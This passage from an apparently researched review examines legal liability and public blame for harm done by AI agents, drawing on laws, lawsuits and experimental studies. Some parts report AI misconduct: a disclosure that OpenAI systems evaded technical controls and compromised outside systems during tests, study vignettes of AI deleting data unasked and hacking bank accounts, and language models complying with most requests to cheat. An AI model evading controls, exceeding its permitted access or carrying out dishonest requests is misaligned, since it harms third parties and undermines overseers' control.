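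*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, proposes extending the rule to whoever runs a model. If Google ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own hardware, Google would be liable for everything the model did, as would a private individual who ran a model at home. The post argues that companies would then invest much more in safeguards and couldn't avoid liability by using someone else's open model.

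Strict liability also affects how much people use a technology. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to use an agent less. Under strict liability it pays for those accidents too, and will stop using agents for tasks where the expected harm exceeds the benefit. The disadvantage is that developers and users may give up on useful systems if they bear the whole cost of accidents but receive only part of the benefit. Herbosch points out that early use of an AI system can improve later versions, and neither today's developer nor today's user can charge for that improvement.

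"Whoever runs the model" is also a vague description of a defendant. In the purchasing example, the laboratory probably hosts the model, the software firm runs the harness and the company gives the instructions. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) argues that whoever accepts a service is responsible for choosing to rely on it. On this view, the agent's owner is responsible for acting on the model's output, and the end user has final responsibility for using the whole chain. This position is unusual among these proposals. It gives the laboratory the weakest incentive to fix the model, although the laboratory may be the only party able to do so. It also assumes that whoever accepts a service understands its risks.

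Liability rules don't help a claimant who can't find anyone to sue. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a Harvard team's scheme, based on medieval English law about animals, that sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held accountable for them. A city's chatbot with a known owner is like a Pomeranian. A system that helps to prioritise emergency patients is like a pit bull, which also has an owner but needs closer regulation. Widely copied open models are like foxes, and dangerous systems with no accountable owner are like wolves, which medieval communities hunted down. Liability rules work for dogs because their owners have something to lose. *Governing agentic AI* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) summarises a similar argument by Shruti Rajagopalan against relying on legal personhood. She argues that nonhuman legal persons, from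 Roman associations to rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could find and question.

### New rules in Colorado and Europe

Under a 2026 Colorado law, if a decision influenced by an automated system violates the state's anti-discrimination law, courts will divide fault between the system's developer and deployer according to how much each contributed. The law covers systems that materially influence consequential decisions about people and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that the law creates no new right for individuals to sue, so the rule applies to discrimination claims that people could already bring.

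A developer isn't liable under the Colorado rule if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer hadn't intended, advertised or agreed to. This exception is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, because its developer may have advertised it for almost anything. Holland & Knight (2026) note that the law also voids contract terms that would make one party pay for another's discrimination. This protects small deployers, who might otherwise have to accept such terms from a large laboratory. The law wouldn't cover the purchasing loss, which involved no discrimination.

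In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims for harm caused by AI easier to prove. Courts could have ordered AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that a provider's fault had caused the harm (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). The claimant would still have had to prove that the provider was at fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally withdrew the proposal that October.

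The EU did adopt a companion proposal, a new Product Liability Directive, in October 2024. It explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Claimants don't have to prove carelessness, but they must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Makers of defective components can also be liable, so a laboratory could be liable if its model made someone else's product unsafe.

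The directive protects only individuals, and it covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not purely financial losses or property used only for business. A family whose home agent floods the kitchen could claim under it, but the purchasing company would have to rely on its contract or on national law. The withdrawn directive might have helped with fault-based claims, which is one reason some politicians want to revive it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for AI liability legislation and includes an interview with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left.

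### Gaps around model developers

The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules to keep AI safe. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether existing law covers rogue agents, and that Congress is drafting bills. Lawsuits can't replace rules if claimants would lose for reasons unrelated to how careful the defendant was.

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. The routes above suggest several reasons. A developer may have no contract with the person who suffers the loss. It can blame the firm that chose the agent's tools and the user who chose its task. To prove that the design was defective, the claimant needs evidence about training, which the developer holds. The developer may also be able to show that it couldn't have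 foreseen a particular use of a general-purpose model.

Liability is harder to divide when more agents are involved. Srinivasan (2026) argues that California's law assumes a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, and that policymakers should require systems to be traceable before harms force courts to improvise. When a company's purchasing agent relies on other companies' vetting and search agents, the company may not know whom to sue until it has everyone's logs.

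Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, but that harder questions arise "when delegation becomes loss of control". He opens with OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its systems had evaded technical controls during security tests and compromised outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

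Product liability fits incidents during testing badly because the laboratory has sold nothing, and there is no contract to sue on. But responsibility is easier to assign, because one organisation built the model, ran it and chose its permissions. OpenAI, like Anthropic after its Claude incidents, would have no deployer or user to blame. A claimant would mainly have to show that the laboratory should have foreseen the danger, and after that summer's incidents no large laboratory can easily claim that it could not have.

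### Dividing the 100,000 dollars

Suppose the purchasing company finds a route that allows it to recover the whole loss, and the fraudster has vanished. A court sets the fraudster aside and divides the fault among the others:

- The company has 30%, because the manager set no rule about new suppliers. Her fault counts as her employer's.
- The software firm has 50%, because it sold an agent that could pay anyone without approval.
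- The laboratory has 20%, because it knew that convincing websites fooled its model and didn't warn the firm.

The company can't recover its own share of the loss, so it claims 70,000 dollars. Under proportionate liability, the software firm owes only its 50,000 share and the laboratory only its 20,000 share. Under joint and several liability, the company can collect the full 70,000 from either one, and whichever pays can then claim the other's share back. The two rules lead to the same result if both defendants can pay, but not if the software firm goes bankrupt.

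| Situation | Company bears | Software firm pays | Laboratory pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay, under either rule | 30,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Firm is bankrupt, proportionate liability | 80,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Firm is bankrupt, joint and several liability | 30,000 | 0 | 70,000 |
| Firm is bankrupt, its share divided among the rest | 60,000 | 0 | 40,000 |

The last row shows a compromise that some legal systems use. The company and the laboratory divide the missing 50,000 dollars in proportion to their shares of fault, 30 to 20, so the company pays another 30,000 and the laboratory another 20,000.

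Proportionate liability makes the injured party bear the risk that a defendant can't pay. That gives the company a reason to buy from firms with money or insurance. This burden is reasonable for a business but harsh for a passer-by who never chose the firm. Joint and several liability puts the risk on the laboratory, which gives it a reason to check its customers or make them carry insurance. The laboratory can fairly complain that it had 20% of the fault and paid 70% of the loss, and it might stop selling to small firms. Colorado's law doesn't create joint and several liability for the discrimination claims it covers. The new EU directive generally imposes it on businesses liable for a defective product, and California keeps it for economic losses.

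The result also depends on whether the court gives the fraudster a share. Suppose it assigns him 60% and divides the other 40% in the same ratio as before, so that the company has 12%, the firm 20% and the laboratory 8%. Under proportionate liability, the company recovers only 28,000 dollars, because it can't collect the fraudster's 60,000. Under joint and several liability, it can recover 88,000. The choice of rule therefore matters much more when the court assigns a share to a deliberate wrongdoer who can't be found, even if every other defendant can pay.

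### Why a judgment doesn't settle blame

The laboratory that pays 70,000 dollars is as much to blame as if it had paid 20,000, because its conduct is the same and only the software firm's bank balance differs. Liability can depend on who has money or insurance, who can spread a cost and what a contract provides, but none of these affects who deserves blame.

Courts also have to decide on the evidence they have. Rivers needed only to find it more likely than not that Air Canada had been careless, and he did so without identifying a careless employee. Anyone who wants to blame a particular person at the airline would need to know who wrote or approved the chatbot's answers and what they could have noticed.

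*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) separates questions of legal status from questions of attribution and governance. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, status concerns whether something is a legal person, attribution concerns how the law assigns intent and responsibility, and governance covers liability, regulation and insurance. A court can therefore attribute the purchasing agent's payment to the company or the software firm without deciding whether the agent understood what it was doing.

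The fault percentages compare only the people and organisations before the court, so they don't measure how much blame each deserves. The shares of the company, the firm and the laboratory would add up to 100% whether all three had made trivial mistakes or all three had been reckless. Someone can also deserve blame but owe nothing. An engineer at the laboratory who hid the test results about fake websites might never appear in the lawsuit, and the laboratory might escape liability because the company had signed away its claim. The manager could still reasonably blame that engineer after the case had closed.

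## How people assign blame and how delegation changes their conduct

A jury can't assign any of the fault for a loss to an AI system, because the system is not a legal person, but jurors may blame it anyway. To find out where that blame would go, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026) asked 199 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree to act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases in which someone lost $100,000.

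In one case, which resembles the purchasing example, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website and doesn't mention that a neighbour's business shares the server. The system finds the server full, assumes that order data more than a week old no longer matters, and deletes it without asking. Most of the data belonged to the neighbour, who had set up the server and ignored two emails recommending backups. In the other cases, a scammer uses a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, a man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan and also fasts on a friend's advice, and a chatbot leaks a novelist's manuscript.

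### Dividing the fault three times

The participants first learned a simplified negligence test covering carelessness, causation and foreseeability. They then divided the fault in three phases:

1. They divided 100% among the victim, the user, the company that had built and deployed the AI system, and the system itself.
2. The researchers told them that the system could bear no fault, and they divided 100% among the other three.
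3. They learned rules that turn fault into money and divided it again, while a calculator displayed what each party might have to pay.

In the first phase, 69 of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both cases (36%) assigned the AI system some fault in at least one of them. Participants assigned it fault in about 40% of verdicts on the manuscript and 37% of those on the deleted data, but in only 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the diet. The researchers wrote the last two cases so that the company's product did not contribute to the harm.

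A juror who gave the system 65% of the fault for the deleted data wrote that it had acted "without checking with anyone first". Another, who gave it 35%, wrote that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they use themselves were hardly more likely to blame the one in the story. The correlations with blame were 0.12 for seeing a capacity for planning and self-control and 0.11 for seeing a capacity for pain and pleasure, and neither was clearly different from zero.

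Three jurors in the manuscript case started with the same verdict and then dealt with the system's 15% in different ways.

| Verdict (% of fault) | Novelist (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, all three jurors | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second phase, juror A | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second phase, juror B | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second phase, juror C | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

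Juror A assigned the system's share of the fault to the company. Juror B increased everyone else's share proportionally. Juror C assigned more fault to the novelist and the editor and reduced the company's share. If both defendants can pay and the court deducts the novelist's own share, he recovers $90,000 under A's verdict, $88,000 under B's and $75,000 under C's.

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the system's fault goes to the victim or the user, and they measure it in two ways. The first assumes that the company should have absorbed all of the system's fault. On that assumption, blame leaked in both B and C, and in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the system (73%). The second assumes that the three remaining parties should have kept their relative shares. On that assumption, blame leaked only in C, and in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). The second measure excludes two verdicts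 that had given the system all the fault, which left no shares to scale up. Both percentages count verdicts with more than a trivial leak, not how much fault moved.

The higher figure depends on the idea that a company should answer for everything its system does, as an employer does for an employee. That idea is reasonable in the manuscript case but not in the kidnapping case, where no evidence showed that the company's tool had made the recording the scammer used. The lower figure treats the system like a bankrupt defendant whose share the others divide. Neither figure shows that removing the AI system caused the shift, because some jurors may have changed their minds anyway, and no comparison group divided the fault a second time without hearing the announcement.

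In the third phase, some jurors learned a rule with a threshold, such as one under which a victim with 50% of the fault recovers nothing. They rarely changed their verdicts to get around it. Ten of their 258 verdicts crossed the threshold, compared with three of 131 among jurors who hadn't heard of it. One juror lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, so that victims can collect from the company if the user has no money. They acknowledge that this wouldn't help when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 verdicts.

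### How much the AI decided for itself

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how independently the AI system acted, which Nguyen and colleagues didn't do. They ran their experiments with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user, Henry Brown, asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly", and it hacks hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated each party on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party without taking blame away from another.

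One experiment, with 159 recruits, had three versions. In the first, Brown told the system to hack the bank. In the second, he gave it the goal of making money and it chose the method. In the third, he only mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the system decided for itself to seek money and influence. A later experiment, with 160 recruits, added a careless developer to the first two versions.

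| What the AI system chose | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor method | 47 | 87 | – |
| Method only | 74 | 50 | – |
| Goal and method | 73 | 49 | – |
| Neither, with a developer in the story | 49 | 88 | 78 |
| Method only, with a developer in the story | 68 | 36 | 82 |

Choosing the method had a large effect on how participants assigned blame, and choosing the goal as well had no further effect. Ratings of who caused the loss followed the same pattern. Sparrow would excuse the people around a machine only if it had chosen its own goals, but participants gave that no extra weight. They also gave Brown 49 points of blame in the version where he asked for nothing, although it is hard to see what he had done to deserve them.

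People blamed the developer heavily in both versions. In one, the developer had found during testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks and released it anyway. In the other, it had skipped tests that might have revealed the problem.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a developer reduces people's judgments of the user but not of the AI. The evidence for that contrast is weak. When the system chose only the method, the user's blame fell from 50 to 36, which was barely statistically significant, and the AI's fell from 74 to 68, which was not significant. The two drops did not differ significantly from each other. The new story also had Brown, the user, go grocery shopping while the system ran, although the developer expected users to supervise it. That should have made him look worse, which makes his lower rating more surprising.

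Another experiment described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The blame assigned to Brown fell from 50 to 28, though he had made the same request. This suggests that a jury might blame the purchasing manager less if his lawyer explained how the system was built.

### Why earlier studies point in different directions

Findings from earlier research on cars seem to conflict on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) wrote stories about a car that kills a pedestrian while a human and a machine share control, with one driving and the other able to take over.

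In some stories, only one driver made a mistake, by taking over and swerving into the pedestrian. Participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. In others, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup driver failed to step in. Participants gave the human about 17 points more blame than the machine in the first study (786 participants) and 13 points more in the second. A machine main driver received 57 points of blame when its backup was human and 68 when its backup was another machine, though it had made the same mistake.

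In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people on average blamed machine drivers slightly more than human drivers for the same mistakes. They ran two studies, with 198 and 317 participants. Each participant read several stories about crashes in which the car had a single driver, either human in every story or a machine in every story. Participants expected machines to make more mistakes than humans, so the extra blame didn't come from a belief that machines drive better. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard, but they had no data to test this.

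Much of the disagreement comes from whether a human in the story also did something wrong. People put more of the blame on the human when one did, as in Awad's stories with two mistakes. Carro and Lagnado's results fit this pattern. When Brown asked for the hacking, he and the system both did wrong, and he got most of the blame. When his request was harmless, the system got more.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI system told Brown to make money and he chose to hack the bank. He received 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for the AI system that made the same choice. This conflicts with Franklin's finding that participants blamed the machine more than the human for the same act. The results may differ because hacking a bank is deliberate and people are surer of a human's intentions than of a machine's, whereas a crash is a failure of skill. Nobody has tested this explanation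 by including both kinds of harm in one experiment.

The studies also differ in what they count as "the machine". Awad and colleagues combined ratings of the car with ratings of the company that made it. In Carro and Lagnado's stories, the developer is rated separately or doesn't appear. A participant who blames the manufacturer would raise the machine's score in the first design but not the second.

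People can also give different answers about who is to blame and who should pay. According to Nguyen and colleagues, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) separates people's attitudes towards blaming a system from their judgments of its designers and users. In another study by the same three researchers and a colleague, people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. Someone can therefore be angry at the purchasing agent but expect the software firm to pay for the harm.

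### What blame ratings are evidence of

These results are useful for predicting how a jury or newspaper will react. They suggest, for example, that a company whose agent chose a harmful method can't assume that its customer will get most of the blame. Even as predictions they are limited, because participants read short stories online in which the facts were certain and decided alone, whereas jurors hear disputed evidence and argue with one another.

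The results show whom people blame, which doesn't establish who deserves it. Courts in medieval France tried and executed pigs for killing children, but those verdicts aren't evidence that pigs can commit murder. Carro and Lagnado say their findings contradict the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible when the AI system acted independently. But people may blame someone even when there is a gap. There was also no gap in Carro and Lagnado's stories with a developer, because the developer had been careless.

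Some of the ratings are clearly a poor guide to how much blame a person deserves. Describing the AI system as two components did not make Brown's request any better. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that participants mainly blamed the driver even when they accepted that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash, in some cases because of unintentional mind-wandering. In earlier studies that it reviews, people shifted blame to the vehicle or its maker when the driver had no way to override the automation. The purchasing manager could likewise attract blame because they have an approval button, and so end up in a moral crumple zone.

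Other judgments were more sensible. Nguyen and colleagues asked their jurors whether each party should have prevented the harm and whether it could have. When two parties differed on these points, jurors gave the one with the greater duty or ability at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares had been assigned at random. Ordinary people seem to use roughly the same criteria as philosophers, though they don't apply them consistently.

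It is also unclear what people mean when they give an AI system 74 points of blame. In Awad's studies, ratings of blame and of causal responsibility were so similar that the researchers combined them. Some participants may have meant only that the machine caused the harm.

In Carro and Lagnado's data, though, an AI system that hacked the bank on a human's orders scored 62 for causing the loss but only 47 for blame. A human who did the same on an AI's orders scored 84 for causing the loss and 87 for blame. Participants apparently thought obeying an order partly excuses a machine but not a person.

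Philosophers who follow Strawson in basing responsibility on social practice have reason to take data on how people assign blame more seriously. Evidence that people had given AI systems a place in that practice would bear directly on whether the systems are responsible. Keshet ties responsibility to commitment, so on that view no survey could affect whether an AI system is responsible.

But the practice has its own standards, and people can be wrong about who or what is exempt from resentment. It would therefore be useful to ask participants whether they still blame the AI system after thinking about what it is, whether they would accept an excuse or an apology from it, and whether punishing it would satisfy them. The reports of these experiments don't mention any such questions.

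The jurors' comments hint at how they understood the system's fault. One wrote in the second phase, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." This juror thought the maker could take over the system's fault. The juror who had given the system 65% of the fault for the deleted data saw no reason to blame the company separately, because it hadn't been directly involved. That reasoning is closer to treating the system as responsible in its own right, but it would also help a careless company avoid blame.

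### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegation also affects how people behave before any harm occurs. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program through one of three interfaces.

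| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | Specified what to report for each number | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked honest, sometimes inflated or always-six data | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

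A second study, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate. About half of those offered a program used it, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

*Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, attributes this to "moral wiggle room". Telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form feels worse than telling them to minimise the tax and looking away. That can't be the whole explanation, since honesty also fell from 95% to about 75% when participants had to spell out every false report, a drop Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected.

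The 15% figure also partly reflects the experiment's design. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time. The main findings held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial, and when they analysed the reported rolls instead of the categories. But having five settings between honesty and profit may encourage people to compromise.

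The participants mostly knew how the programs would behave. When a separate group looked at the three sets of training data, their most common prediction for each program was correct. Someone who picks the always-six data knows roughly what will happen and could have prevented it, so they meet the usual conditions for blame about as well as someone who types in the sixes.

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, both for a human agent and for a language model. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more of it from the machine than from the human. In a similar experiment, participants reported income on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. These participants did ask for slightly more cheating from machines, wanting a machine to declare 83% of their income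 on average and a human to declare 85%.

The human and AI agents differed far more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, carried out about 95% of such requests in the dice task and 60% in the tax task. A company that replaces a human buyer with an AI agent may therefore lose a safeguard it was unaware of, an employee who would have refused to cheat.

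Warnings reduced the models' compliance with requests to cheat but usually didn't eliminate it. In the dice task, a general reminder about fairness worked well only on GPT-4, the oldest of the four models. The most effective warning for all four was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a direct replication with newer ones. *Replication Report*, by Deer, Krishna and Zhang, re-examines a related experiment, but that experiment concerns AI advice rather than delegation. The compliance rates are therefore weak evidence about today's agents. The results for the dial and the training data should stay relevant longer, because they depend on how people behaved with very simple programs.

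Agents that refuse to cheat would help, but their developers might struggle to sell them. When Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent by its past reports, the participants preferred dishonest ones, and they were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which an AI technology that at first increases cooperation can make cooperative preferences less common, and so eventually reduce demand for itself.

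The dishonesty experiments and Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that someone who wants a dishonest result without the blame has an incentive to keep the instruction vague. People ask for more cheating when they only have to state a goal, and observers blame a user much less for stating a goal (50 points) than for ordering the crime (87). Brown's story doesn't quite test whether vagueness would protect such a person, because nothing in it suggests that he hoped for a crime. Observers might be harsher on a user who did.

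The purchasing manager's instruction to keep costs down was equally vague. An honest manager could have given it, but so could one who preferred not to know why some parts were so cheap. Köbis and colleagues distinguished such cases by asking people which number they had expected the agent to report for each roll. An investigator could similarly ask the manager what she had expected the agent to do if the cheapest supplier turned out to use forced labour.
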